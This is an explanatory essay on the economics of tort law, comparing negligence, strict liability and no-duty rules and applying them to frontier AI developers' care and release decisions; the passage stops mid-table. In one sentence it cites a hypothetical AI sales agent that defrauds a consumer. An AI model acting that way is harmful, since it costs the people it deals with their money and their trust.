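# How no-duty rules affect the scale and care of risky activities, and what this means for frontier AI

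## Care, activity and duty in accident law

Tort law is the branch of private law that lets people sue whoever harmed them for money, called damages. In the United States it is mainly state law, made mostly by judges deciding cases, though legislatures can change it by statute. Economists study how it affects behavior before an accident, since people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to avoid causing it. How strong that reason is depends on the rule a court will apply, and a rule that makes people more careful may not make them do less of a risky activity.

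*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is a little prettier than a much shorter one. Ramakrishnan observes that few judges, if any, would let a jury hold the driver liable on the ground that the view was not worth the danger. Yet however well he drives, every extra mile gives him another chance of hitting a pedestrian.

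The driver has chosen a care level and an activity level. His care level is how much money, time or attention he puts into precautions for each unit of the activity, here each mile. These precautions include keeping to a sensible speed and checking the mirrors. His activity level is how much of the activity he does, however carefully, which here is the number of miles he drives. Both affect expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, a 3% chance of a $100,000 loss is an expected harm of $3,000. If a mile of careful driving still exposes pedestrians to an expected harm of two cents, a five-mile trip exposes them to ten cents and a 25-mile trip to fifty, even though each mile is equally dangerous.

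Some choices are hard to classify as either care or activity level. The economist Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, counts picking a safe route as a form of care by a driver. The law-review article *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* treats choosing an SUV over a compact car, or a rottweiler over a poodle, as a choice about the mode of an activity, separate from both how much of it someone does and how carefully they do it. The classification matters because courts scrutinize some of these choices closely and others hardly at all.

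### Negligence and the Hand test

Most accident cases in the United States are decided under negligence law, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person (the plaintiff) must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by not taking reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates. A pedestrian hit by the scenic driver could easily show duty and injury, but the claim would fail at breach because he was driving properly.

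The best-known test for breach comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from a New York pier with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant there. He put the question as algebra: with P the probability of the accident, L the loss if it happens and B the burden of the precaution, a party who omits the precaution is at fault if

B < P × L.

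The harbor was busy and the wind strong, so Hand found that the risk outweighed the cost of an attendant.

*Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, an introductory essay from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, illustrates negligence with a chimney whose sparks blow onto the neighbor's roof. There is a 1% chance of a fire that would do $10,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $100. An owner who goes without an $80 spark-catcher is negligent, because it costs less than the expected loss. If the only spark-catcher on sale cost $200, going without it would not be negligent. Each added precaution has to be compared with the further reduction in expected loss it brings. A $30 coat of fireproof paint that cuts the expected loss from $100 to $10 is worth buying. A second $30 coat would remove only the last $10, so reasonable care does not require it, even though the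 two coats together cost $60 and remove the whole $100.

That last $10 is residual harm, the expected harm that remains after reasonable care. Under negligence, the neighbor bears it. Once the chimney has its first coat, its owner can burn logs every night of the winter instead of one night a week. The neighbor's risk grows with the number of fires, but the owner owes nothing if the roof burns, so the prospect of damages gives him no reason to limit his activity level.

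The idea of reasonable care does not require this result, since a court could ask whether a person was unreasonable to light so many fires or drive so many miles. According to the Berkman Klein Center's essay, courts rarely do, largely because they cannot work out what the right amount would be. To judge the scenic trip, a jury would have to put a value on the driver's enjoyment of the view, and then do the same for everyone else's trips. But Ramakrishnan cites decisions in which judges accepted that a company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he argues that releasing a dangerous AI model could be a breach in the same way. The gap between care and activity is therefore more a habit of courts than a logical limit on negligence, though the habit is strong in ordinary cases such as driving. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gave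 the economic argument its standard form.

### Strict liability

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, whether or not they took reasonable care. The usual examples are blasting and keeping wild animals. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that a neighbor must pay if rubble from their dynamite hits someone or their pet tiger bites off a hand, even if they took every sensible precaution.

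Under this rule, the truck driver's expected damages rise with the distance he drives. The scenic route is twenty miles longer, and at two cents a mile it adds forty cents to the damages he can expect to pay. He will still take it if the view is worth more than forty cents to him, and economists would say he should. Otherwise he will take the short road. No court has to decide how much driving is right, because the driver takes the pedestrians' losses into account when he decides.

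Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would struggle to assess. Shavell's 2018 article gives the example of a construction firm with an aging crane. A newer crane would be safer, but it would be hard to prove at trial that the firm clearly needed one, so under negligence the firm might keep the old crane and expect to avoid liability. Under strict liability, the firm pays for crane accidents whether or not it was at fault, so it will buy the new crane if that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. Strict liability likewise gives drivers a reason to check their mirrors, even though nobody else can see how often they do.

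American courts nevertheless keep strict liability within narrow bounds. They look to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and scholars. It reserves this form of strict liability for activities that create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving fails the second because most adults do it. Some courts have also classed running a dam, irrigating crops, hauling hazardous substances and setting off fireworks as common. Shavell thinks the second condition is a mistake, because it exempts dangerous activities when they are most widespread, and he found no other country that imposes it. Much of the United States still applies it, and in *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) describes negligence as the dominant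 rule there in practice.

### Duty, and what happens without it

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward a person. If the defendant owed no such duty to the person harmed, that person's negligence claim fails, however carelessly the defendant behaved.

In most accident cases, nobody disputes that the defendant had a duty of care. Under the Restatement's rule, which Geistfeld (2009) quotes, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care". The duty does not depend on a contract. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe it as owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. For a long time, though, courts let people sue over a careless sale or service only if they had a contract, or something close to one, with the seller, so someone hurt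 by a faulty product that their husband or wife had bought could not recover.

Under the Restatement, a court may make an exception and declare that there is no duty in a whole class of cases when a principle or policy weighs against liability in that class. Such a no-duty rule, which can also come from a statute, means that an actor owes no duty of care to a class of people or for a class of losses. States differ on how to decide whether a duty exists. Iowa's courts used to weigh the relationship between the parties, the foreseeability of the harm and public policy, but adopted the Restatement's approach in 2009 (Smith 2023).

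CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American torts casebook, describes duty as the only one of the claim's four elements that the judge decides, as a question of law. Judges are given this question because they see the same kinds of accident repeatedly and can sort them into categories, while most jurors hear a case once or twice in their lives. A ruling that there was no duty therefore ends the negligence claim before anyone considers how careful the defendant was.

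The scenic driver, by contrast, wins because he drove well. If he reads his phone on tomorrow's trip and hits somebody, he will lose, which gives him a reason to put the phone away. He would win both cases under a hypothetical, and absurd, rule that truck drivers owe no duty to pedestrians. Fear of the police, of losing his license or of hurting someone might still keep him attentive, but the prospect of damages would not.

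Real no-duty rules are less sweeping. Courts have held that a car dealer has no duty to find out whether customers have valid driver's licenses. If an unlicensed buyer runs someone over, a dealer who never asks is therefore no more liable than one who always does. Both still owe the ordinary duty of care in other respects, such as keeping their own test drives safe.

### Who is left out

A no-duty rule can exclude people because of their relationship to the defendant. Those excluded are usually remote victims, meaning strangers who never dealt with the defendant and were harmed through somebody else, like the pedestrian hit by the car dealer's unlicensed customer. One reason for drawing this line is the number of people who might otherwise sue. Van der Merwe et al. note that judges sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is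 unfair or bad for society.

Other rules depend on what the victim lost, so the same person can be protected against one loss but not another. The main one concerns pure economic loss, which is financial loss not caused by injury to the claimant's own body or property. If a careless digger cuts a power cable, the electricity company can recover the cost of the cable, but an office that has to close for the day generally cannot recover the fees it would have earned. Courts recognize a duty to avoid such losses only in narrow circumstances, and they are nearly as reluctant to recognize one for purely emotional harm. The distinction could matter for AI. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, and concludes that under existing doctrine the developer owed no duty because the consumer lost only money.

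Legislatures can produce similar results by statute. Congress, for example, shielded vaccine manufacturers from much of the litigation they faced. A statute can also preserve the right to sue but limit how much plaintiffs can recover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of nuclear power producers and required them to buy insurance up to the cap, so they did not have to pay for harm beyond it.

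An excluded victim is someone who is harmed by an activity but cannot sue because of a no-duty rule. The protected share is the fraction of an activity's expected harm that falls on people who can sue. An example in the Berkman Klein Center's essay shows why this share matters, although the obstacle in that example is the expense of a lawsuit. A factory's pollution costs each of 100 people living downstream $10, or $1,000 in all, and a $750 filter would prevent it. Under the Hand test, the factory is negligent if it does not fit the filter. But if only 60 of the residents can afford to sue, the factory expects to pay $600, so it saves $150 by continuing to pollute. A rule that the factory owed no duty to the other 40 would give it the same incentive, with a protected share of 60%. Without the filter, all 100 residents are harmed, including the 60 who can sue.

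### External costs, external benefits and AI

The $400 that the factory never has to pay and the danger to pedestrians on the scenic route are both external costs, meaning harm from an activity that falls on others rather than on the actor. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) applies the same idea to AI companies, whose systems create risks that the companies do not bear. He notes that the textbook response is to make whoever creates the cost pay it.

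Activities can also have external benefits, which are gains to others that the actor isn't paid for. A vaccine protects people who never bought a dose. If its maker must pay for every injury but cannot charge for that wider protection, it may produce too little or leave the market. Ramakrishnan makes this argument against strict liability for AI. He also notes that judges sometimes deny a duty for a related reason, because they think liability would burden the community too much. Weil would rather subsidize the benefits directly and leave liability unchanged.

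Like the truck driver, a frontier developer (a company that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose AI models) chooses both a level of care and a level of activity. Its care level includes how thoroughly it tests a model and what safeguards and monitoring it uses. Its activity level includes how many customers get access, how many copies run at once and how early it releases the model. The people at risk include non-users, who are neither customers nor operators of the system, such as a hospital patient whose records are stolen by someone using the model to write malicious code.

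Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is possible, but van der Merwe and his co-authors expect courts to be slow to extend it. The scope of developers' duty is also unsettled. Abungu (2026), writing about autonomous AI agents, wants courts to decide duty through clear categories that favor plaintiffs and leave detailed factual questions to breach and causation. A court or legislature could instead draw categories under which developers owe no duty to some non-users.

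If negligence already lets a careful company release as widely and as soon as it likes, how much more harm follows when a no-duty rule removes part of its reason to be careful? Does the rule also change the scale and timing of release?

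## What the basic model predicts under each rule

In his 1980 article, Shavell wrote the driver's two choices as a maximization problem and solved it under each liability rule. Let s be the driver's activity level in miles, and let u(s) be what those miles are worth to him in money. Each extra mile is worth less than the one before. Let x be what he spends on care per mile, and let h(x) be the expected harm each mile does to other people. More spending on care reduces this harm, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. At any level of care, twice as many miles cause twice as much expected harm.

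Social welfare is what the driving is worth, minus the cost of care and the harm:

W = u(s) − s[x + h(x)].

Finding the best outcome takes two steps. The best level of care is the one that makes x + h(x), the full cost of a mile to everyone, as small as possible. Call it x₁. It is the same however far he drives, because a precaution that is worth taking on one mile is worth taking on the next. The driver should then add miles until the last one is worth exactly its full cost:

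u′(s) = x₁ + h(x₁),

where u′(s) is the value of one more mile.

This version of the model makes several simplifying assumptions. Only the driver can affect the risk, and his driving benefits no one else, so u(s) covers only his own gains. He cares about expected costs, not uncertainty itself. Courts measure care and harm correctly, and a liable driver can pay in full, though some real defendants cannot.

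### Solving the model under each rule

Under strict liability, the driver pays for his care and for all the harm, so he chooses s and x to maximize

u(s) − s[x + h(x)].

This is the same expression as social welfare. He picks x₁ because it minimizes his own cost per mile, and he stops driving when another mile would be worth less than its full cost.

Under negligence, suppose the court sets the standard of reasonable care at x₁. A driver who spends at least x₁ owes nothing, so he has no reason to spend more. A driver who spends less has to pay damages, and each mile costs him x + h(x). That sum cannot be lower than x₁ + h(x₁), since x₁ is the level that makes it smallest, so it must be higher than x₁ alone. Meeting the standard is therefore his cheapest option. He then chooses his mileage to maximize

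u(s) − s × x₁,

which means driving until u′(s) = x₁. The residual harm, h(x₁), no longer enters his calculation, so he drives some miles that are worth more to him than his care costs but less than the care and the harm together.

If he owes no duty to anyone on the road, he maximizes

u(s) − s × x.

Care now costs him money without saving him any, so he sets x at zero. He drives until another mile has no value to him, which is where u′(s) = 0.

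Replacing strict liability with negligence thus changes only the activity level, while replacing negligence with no duty changes both activity and care. Without a duty, the driver spends nothing on care, so each mile costs him less and he drives more. The increase depends on how much he saves. If care costs little, a no-duty rule hardly changes his mileage, though it can make each mile much more dangerous.

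Shavell concludes that when the victims are strangers who cannot affect the risk, strict liability gives the best result, negligence the second best and no liability the worst. Negligence falls short only because courts leave out of the standard of care how much of the activity people do. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, cites one exception, a comment in an earlier Restatement that merely driving down a narrow, icy mountain road may be negligent unless the route is very useful. Shavell (1980) adds that if courts also leave out research into safer technology, firms will do too little of it, wherever one draws the disputed line between care and activity.

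### A worked example

This original example uses hypothetical numbers. A firm flies delivery drones over a town, and the only people at risk are strangers on the ground. One unit is a thousand flights, and money is in thousands of dollars. The s-th unit is worth 20 − s to the firm, so s units are worth u(s) = 20s − s²/2 in total. Better maintenance costs 3 per unit and cuts expected harm per unit from 10 to 4. Because it costs less than the 6 of harm it prevents, it is reasonable care under the Hand test.

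Under strict liability, each unit costs the firm 3 for maintenance and 4 in expected damages, so it flies until 20 − s = 7, which gives 13 units. Under negligence, each unit costs only the 3 for maintenance, so the firm flies 17. With no duty, it skips maintenance and flies all 20 units that are worth anything to it.

| Rule | Firm's cost per unit | Units | Total harm | Firm's net gain | Victims' uncompensated loss | Welfare |
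|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 7 | 13 | 52 | 84.5 | 0 | 84.5 |
| Negligence | 3 | 17 | 68 | 144.5 | 68 | 76.5 |
| No duty | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The four extra units under negligence are each worth less than 7, and together they reduce welfare by 8. The no-duty rule reduces welfare far more. The firm gains 55.5, but the victims lose 132, and the harm cancels out all of the activity's value to society.

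Most of that 132 comes from carelessness. Dropping maintenance adds 6 of harm to each of the 17 units the firm would have flown anyway, or 102 in total. The three extra units, at 10 each, add the other 30. If maintenance had cost 5.5 per unit, still less than the harm it prevents, the firm would have flown 14.5 units under a negligence rule, and a no-duty rule would have added 5.5 units instead of three. Those extra units would account for 55 of an increase of 142. A no-duty rule therefore increases scale most in activities where reasonable care is expensive.

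### When only some victims can sue

Real no-duty rules usually exclude only some victims, so let φ be the share of victims who are protected. Suppose for now that a court weighs the harm to everyone when it decides what care is reasonable, even though only the protected victims can collect damages. The court still expects the firm to maintain its drones.

A careful firm spends 3 per unit on care and pays no damages. A careless firm pays 10φ per unit in damages, where φ is the protected share. Taking care is therefore cheaper for the firm only if 10φ > 3, or φ > 0.3.

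At φ = 0.4, carelessness would cost the firm 4 per unit, so it takes care and flies 17 units, as it would if everyone could sue. The excluded victims also benefit, because the same well-maintained drones fly over them. They would lose this benefit if the firm could take care toward only some people, for example by sending its oldest drones over neighborhoods where nobody can sue. A protected share of 60% was too low in the factory example because the filter cost three quarters of the harm it prevented, whereas drone maintenance costs only half of the harm it prevents.

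At φ = 0.25, a careless firm pays only 2.5 in damages per unit, so it skips the maintenance and flies until 20 − s = 2.5. This gives 17.5 units, 175 of harm and welfare of about 21.9. Without those damages, it would fly 20 units.

In this example, excluding half the victims changes nothing, but excluding three quarters raises total harm from 68 to 175. The jump occurs when the protected share falls below 0.3. Tabbach (2008) similarly finds in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity* that slight errors in estimating damages do not affect whether injurers meet the standard of care.

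The threshold of 0.3 depends on the assumption that a careless firm pays for all the harm to protected victims, including the part that would have happened anyway. Porat (2011) describes full payment as the normal rule in *Misalignments in Tort Law*. He notes that payment for part of the harm would be enough where precautions are very cheap, but that negligence law uses one rule for all cases and is designed to require as little information as possible. If the firm instead paid only for the harm that maintenance would have prevented, carelessness would cost it 6φ per unit, and care would be worth its cost only above φ = 0.5. Plaintiffs do have to prove that the carelessness caused their injury, and Hylton (2015) finds in *Causation and Care in Tort Law* that this requirement can produce either too much care or too little.

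The results are worse if the court counts only harm to people who can sue. Maintenance costs 3 and prevents 6φ of that harm, so the court requires it only when φ, the protected share, is above 0.5. At φ = 0.4, maintenance would prevent only 2.4 of protected harm, so a firm that skips it is no longer negligent. The firm owes nothing, even to the 40% who kept the right to sue, and it flies 20 units.

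| Protected share | Harm the court counts | Does the firm take care? | Units | Total harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | All | No | 17.5 | 175 | 21.9 |
| 0.25 | Protected only | No | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.4 | All | Yes | 17 | 68 | 76.5 |
| 0.4 | Protected only | No | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Either | Yes | 17 | 68 | 76.5 |

It is unclear whether courts count unrecoverable harm when they decide negligence. Porat imagines a precaution that costs 7 and would prevent 10 of expected harm, half of it emotional harm for which nobody can recover. A court could compare 7 with 10 and find negligence, or compare 7 with 5 and find none, and Porat is not certain which it would do. Even if courts would find negligence, the injurer might skip the precaution, since paying 5 in expected damages is cheaper than spending 7.

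Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, argues that duty has to be settled before the standard of care, because nobody can decide how much care is reasonable without knowing which risks count. On his view, risks outside the duty therefore don't affect how much care is required. His example is a careless driver who runs over the owner of a small business, which foreseeably distresses the owner's family and puts five employees out of work. In most cases neither the family nor the employees can sue, so their losses do not raise the driver's standard of care. He considers this inefficient because it leaves "large swaths of social harms" out of account.

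Geistfeld's reading follows closely from how courts define duty, but it is less clear whether jurors follow it. As he points out, most states tell jurors to ask how a reasonably careful person would have behaved, and a juror might well think of the family. He also cites surveys in which jurors and many judges demanded more care than a cost-benefit comparison would require when serious injury was at stake. If a court values protected injuries at more than their cost in money, it will require care at some protected shares below 0.5, though it will still give no weight to injuries to the excluded victims.

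### When victims can also reduce the risk

Pedestrians can look both ways, and they can also walk less. Shavell's 2005 survey adds both choices to the model. If victims spend y on care for each unit of their own activity t, which is worth v(t) to them, and expected harm depends on how much both sides do and how carefully they do it, welfare becomes

W = u(s) + v(t) − sx − ty − s × t × h(x, y).

No liability rule based on the two sides' care gets all four choices right. The driver will choose the right mileage only if he bears the whole loss from accidents, and the pedestrian will choose the right amount of walking only if she does too. Damages only move the loss from one to the other, so they cannot make both bear all of it. Having the driver pay the state for the harm while the pedestrian bears her own losses could solve the problem, because both would then face the whole loss.

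Strict liability on its own gives victims no financial reason to be careful, since they expect full compensation. Courts therefore combine it with a defense of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Victims then take care but still do too much of whatever puts them at risk. Shavell's 2002 paper gives an example in which injurers gain 35 from their activity and victims gain 8 from theirs. If both take part, care costs injurers 3 and victims 2, and 6 of expected harm remains. The total gain is then 35 + 8 − 11 = 32, compared with 35 if only the injurers take part, so it would be better for the victims to stay away. Under strict liability with the defense, they take part anyway, because they spend 2 on care, know they will be compensated for any harm, and gain 6.

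Negligence has the opposite flaw, because injurers may take part when they should stay away. If injurers gain only 8 and victims 25, the injurers should stay away, but they take part because they can avoid liability by spending 3 on care. The better rule depends on whose activity matters more. Shavell notes that if victims are only doing ordinary things, such as going to work, there is little reason to restrict them for the sake of somebody else's dangerous activity.

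In this model, victims have a reason to protect themselves under negligence as well as under a no-duty rule, so getting victims to take care is not a reason to prefer no duty. Careful injurers owe nothing under negligence, so victims bear the remaining losses and do what they can to reduce them. Removing the duty leaves this incentive in place but removes the injurers' incentive to take care. In another of Shavell's examples, care and accidents together cost 11 when injurers and victims are both careful. With no liability, victims still take care but injurers do not, and the total is 14.

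Shavell finds that, among strangers, having no liability is always worse than whichever suits the case better, negligence or strict liability with the defense. A no-duty rule could do better than strict liability without the defense if controlling victims mattered more than controlling injurers.

### Customers and strangers

Pedestrians can influence a trucking company only through the threat of a lawsuit, while its customers can also take their business elsewhere. In the 2002 paper, Shavell says that customers care about the full price of a product, meaning its market price plus whatever accident losses they expect to bear themselves.

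Suppose a product costs 10 to make, and spending another 2 on safety cuts the expected harm per unit from 9 to 3. Five people value the product at 40, 20, 17, 13 and 11, and competition keeps the price equal to the firm's costs. With the safety spending, each unit costs society 15 (10 + 2 + 3), so only the first three people should buy one.

The first case is harm to strangers, as in his example of a gasoline tanker that explodes beside a road. Under strict liability, the price includes expected damages and comes to 15, and three people buy. Under negligence, the price covers the firm's care but no damages, so it is 12 and a fourth person buys. With no duty, the price falls to 10 and all five buy an unsafe product. Total expected harm is 9 under strict liability, 12 under negligence and 45 with no duty.

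If the victims are the buyers, as when a water heater bursts in a buyer's home, the result without liability depends on what they know. The table applies the same numbers to each case.

| Who bears the harm, with no liability | Does the firm take care? | Market price | Full price as buyers see it | Units sold | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who know each firm's risk | Yes | 12 | 15 | 3 | 9 |
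| Buyers who know only the average risk | No | 10 | 19 | 2 | 18 |
| Buyers who think there is no risk | No | 10 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Strangers | No | 10 | 10 | 5 | 45 |

When buyers know how risky each firm is, the outcome is the same as under liability. A firm that skipped the safety spending could charge 10, but buyers would add the expected harm of 9, for a full price of 19, and go to a competitor whose full price is 15. If buyers can judge only the industry as a whole, no firm gains by being safer, because nobody would notice, but buyers still protect themselves by purchasing less. When the victims are strangers, the result is the same as with buyers who know nothing about the risk, because the people deciding whether to buy are not the people who will be hurt. Even strangers who fully understand the danger have no say in the sale. Shavell points out that they also can't easily pay the firm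 to be careful, because the firm would have to negotiate with everyone it might injure.

Customers' own knowledge protects them more in some markets than in others. Shavell thinks that buyers understand the risks of hammers and bicycles fairly well, and those of cars, drugs and machinery much less well. Businesses that buy repeatedly and in bulk are likely to know more than households. Sellers have little reason to advertise their products' dangers. Strict liability avoids the problem of buyers' ignorance for losses that money can make good, because the price then includes the expected harm whether or not the buyer knows about it. Money cannot make good a death, so a buyer who underestimates the risk of death will still buy too much.

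According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), Polinsky and Shavell used this distinction in 2010 to argue that firms should pay only for harm to third parties, since the market price already makes them bear the harm to customers. Goldberg and Zipursky replied that the two groups can be hard to separate. For example, a smoker's family breathes the smoke at home, and it is not obvious which group they belong to. The argument also assumes that customers are well informed, which is doubtful for many modern products, according to the 2002 paper.

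Neither objection applies to victims who are clearly strangers, and no-duty rules usually exclude these people. The model therefore implies that these rules remove liability where nothing else in the market replaces it. A company that buys an AI coding tool can ask whether the tool will damage its own systems, and it may pay more for a safer one. It has much less reason to ask whether other users of the same AI could steal a hospital patient's records.

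### Prices and the number of firms

An industry's activity level depends on how many firms are in it and how much each one produces. Polinsky's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence in a Market Setting* (1980) studies a competitive industry of identical firms. In the main version of his model, the harm a firm does depends on its care but not on its output. Care and damages are then fixed costs, like rent, and do not affect the cost of making one more unit.

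When the number of firms is fixed, strict liability and negligence lead to the same efficient price and output. The two rules differ once firms can enter and leave, because new firms enter until the price falls to the average cost of production. Under strict liability, that cost includes the harm. Under negligence, careful firms do not pay for the harm, so the price ends up too low and too many firms enter, each producing too little. Adding output to the standard of care would not solve this, as Shavell acknowledges, because no single firm is responsible for the size of the industry. Every firm could produce a reasonable amount and there could still be too many of them.

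With no duty, firms also save the cost of care, so by the same reasoning the price falls further and more firms enter. Polinsky's version may fit some of AI developers' precautions better than the truck driver example does. Testing a model before release costs about the same however many people later use it, so skipping the tests would make it cheaper to start a company or release another model, but not to answer another query. Monitoring how customers use a model costs more as use grows, so it is more like the driver's care.

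Both economists suggest that courts could partly correct the excess activity under negligence by requiring more care than would otherwise be worth its cost. The extra spending raises prices and so reduces the activity. Polinsky finds that the best standard may even be strict enough to produce the same price and number of firms as strict liability. In the drone example, suppose a further precaution would cost 2 per unit and cut expected harm from 4 to 2.2. It fails the Hand test because it prevents only 1.8 of harm. If the court required it anyway, the firm would comply, since care would cost it 5 per unit, while basic maintenance plus damages would cost 7. It would fly 15 units instead of 17, and welfare would rise from 76.5 to 79.5.

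The tougher standard fails if too few victims can sue. When the protected share is 0.4, the firm's cost per unit is 5 if it meets that standard, 4.6 if it does only the basic maintenance (3 plus 1.6 in damages), and 4 in damages if it takes no care. It therefore takes no care, flies 16 units and causes 160 of harm, compared with 68 under the ordinary standard.

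## The case for a no-duty rule as a subsidy

In the basic model, nobody outside the drone firm gains from its flights, but many real activities help outsiders as well as endangering them. A driver who commutes by car, for example, can give a coworker a lift. In *Duty in Tort Law* (2006), Hylton uses such external benefits to defend no-duty rules on economic grounds. He argues that strict liability and no-duty rules are complementary ways to control the scale of activities. Strict liability shrinks activities that harm outsiders much more than they help them, and a no-duty rule enlarges those that help outsiders much more than they harm them.

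Hylton (2024), in *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*, calls this the "missing markets" framework, in which courts step in where the people affected cannot bargain. He explains that a driver cannot know in advance whom he will hit, so he cannot negotiate with that person over his speed or mileage. People rarely pay for the coworker's lift either, so what the driver pays and earns reflects neither the harm nor the benefit.

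### Four rules and the scale each produces

Hylton sorts legal rules by their effect on the scale of an activity. A property rule prohibits the activity unless the affected person consents, as when a landowner wins an injunction against a trespasser. Strict liability permits the activity but taxes it, while negligence leaves its scale unchanged. A no-duty rule subsidizes the activity by sparing the actor the cost of care.

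He draws the argument as a graph, with the scale of an activity on the horizontal axis. The curve for the private benefit of each extra unit slopes down, because a car owner drives to work before he drives anywhere he could easily walk. The curve for the private cost of each extra unit slopes up, because the car wears out and the driver's own exposure to accidents grows. The social benefit curve lies above the private benefit curve by the amount of the external benefit, and the social cost curve lies above the private cost curve by the amount of the external cost. The actor stops where the private curves cross, but the best scale for society is where the social curves cross.

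| External costs and benefits | Best scale for society | Hylton's rule | Where the actor stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal | Same as the private choice | Negligence | Private benefit equals private cost |
| Costs much larger | Smaller | Strict liability | Private benefit equals social cost |
| Benefits much larger | Larger | No duty | Private benefit equals private cost without care |
| Costs too large at any scale | Zero | Property rule | Does not start |

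The match is meant to be approximate. A strictly liable actor pays for the external harm but receives nothing for the external benefit, so he does slightly too little of the activity. If each unit of drone flights gave outsiders a benefit of 1, the best scale would be 14 units. Strict liability would produce 13 and negligence 17, so Hylton would accept strict liability as the closer of the two.

Negligence also suits people who expose each other to similar risks. If two careful drivers are equally dangerous to each other, strict liability makes each pay for the other's injuries and collect for his own. Under negligence, each bears the cost of his own injuries. The expected cost is the same, so each drives the same amount under either rule.

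### Zoos, pipelines and water mains

Hylton thinks his account explains court decisions better than Shavell's. Every risky activity causes some harm even when people take reasonable care, so an argument for strict liability based on that harm would cover almost all of them, including ordinary driving. Courts have never gone that far. They hold the owner of a backyard lion strictly liable even if he keeps it in an impenetrable steel cage, but some courts have judged zoos by the negligence standard. Hylton attributes the difference to the zoos' benefits to the public.

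His 2024 article adds the examples of wildlife parks, dogs that control predators, and cattle in prairie states. In all three cases, courts have been reluctant to impose strict liability even though the animals remain hard to control. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), judges exempted a water supply from strict liability because of its benefits to society. William Landes and Richard Posner's rival theory, that strict liability pushes dangerous activities to safer locations, explains these exceptions less well.

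Scholars disagree about whether an activity's usefulness to the public justifies a lighter rule. Hylton lists natural gas pipelines among the activities with high external benefits, while Shavell counts gas transmission among the common but dangerous activities that tort law regulates inadequately. Part of the disagreement is about which benefits are external. Gas customers pay for their gas and visitors to many zoos buy tickets, so sellers already have a reason to provide those benefits. Only benefits that nobody pays for can justify a subsidy.

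These examples also support only part of Hylton's theory. In each, the courts moved from strict liability to negligence, which is evidence that judges weigh external benefits when they choose between those two rules. But a zoo under a negligence rule still has to lock its cages, and a no-duty rule would remove its legal reason to do so.

### Three functions of no-duty rules

Hylton gives no-duty rules three functions, and only one of them is to subsidize an activity.

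Some no-duty rules protect property rights. A landowner need not warn trespassers about a patch of quicksand, though he may not set traps for them. If he had to make his land safe for people who had no right to be there, part of the land's value to him would pass to them. Hylton's hardest example is *Gladon v. Greater Cleveland Regional Transit Authority* (1996). Two men beat up a passenger waiting for a train and left him with his leg across a rail, and an approaching train failed to stop in time. The court classed him as a trespasser, so the railroad had no duty to discover him. Hylton defends the rule because it must also cover people who run along the tracks for fun.

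Other no-duty rules avoid interfering with a market that already works. Tenants usually know as much as their landlord about the condition of their apartments, so a riskier apartment can rent for less, and tenants who mind the risk can pay more for a safer one. A duty to inspect every apartment would take away that choice. Hylton treats the bar on claims for pure economic loss as another rule that prevents liability from distorting prices. But he accepts that courts have reason to make landlords guard common areas against crime, because attacks are rare and their likelihood changes in ways that tenants cannot see. As before, the market argument is weakest for strangers.

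The remaining function of no-duty rules is to subsidize, and Hylton's clearest example is rescue. In *Eckert v. Long Island Railroad* (1871), a man threw a child clear of an oncoming train and was killed by it. The railroad argued that he had been careless of his own safety, which would normally have defeated the claim. The court held that a rescuer's carelessness defeats the claim only if it is rash or reckless. Hylton says courts subsidize rescue by suspending the duty to look after oneself. He concedes that rescuers hardly ever think about compensation, but considers it enough that judges recognize the value of rescue. That recognition may justify the rule, but if rescuers hardly ever think about compensation, the rule is weak evidence that a subsidy changes anyone's behavior.

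Rescue also avoids the main drawback of a no-duty rule, because a careless rescuer endangers himself and would fear the train whatever the law said. Hylton's other examples are football players, who owe opponents no duty of care, and lawyers, who owe none to the other side in a lawsuit. Society wants aggressive conduct in both settings, so some of the care lost without a duty is care that nobody wanted. A bystander under a drone, by contrast, wants the drone maintained and cannot maintain it herself.

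The same theory has to explain why people generally have no duty to rescue others. Hylton gives the example of someone reading at the beach who ignores a drowning stranger. That person did not create the risk, so a duty to rescue would in effect tax reading at the beach. Hylton's explanation also covers exceptions to the rule. Someone who carries a sick person away from other help and then neglects him has made his position worse, and courts do impose a duty in such cases.

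### Adding an external benefit to the example

The drone example can test the subsidy argument. The earlier numbers stay the same, with maintenance costing 3 per unit and cutting expected harm from 10 to 4, but each unit of flights now gives outsiders a benefit of 8. For example, the firm might deliver emergency medicine and reduce the spread of disease. With proper maintenance, each unit costs society 3 + 4 = 7, so the best scale is where 20 − s + 8 = 7, or 21 units, one more than the firm would fly even if care were free.

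| Rule | Units | Firm's net gain | Outsiders' benefit | Victims' uncompensated loss | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
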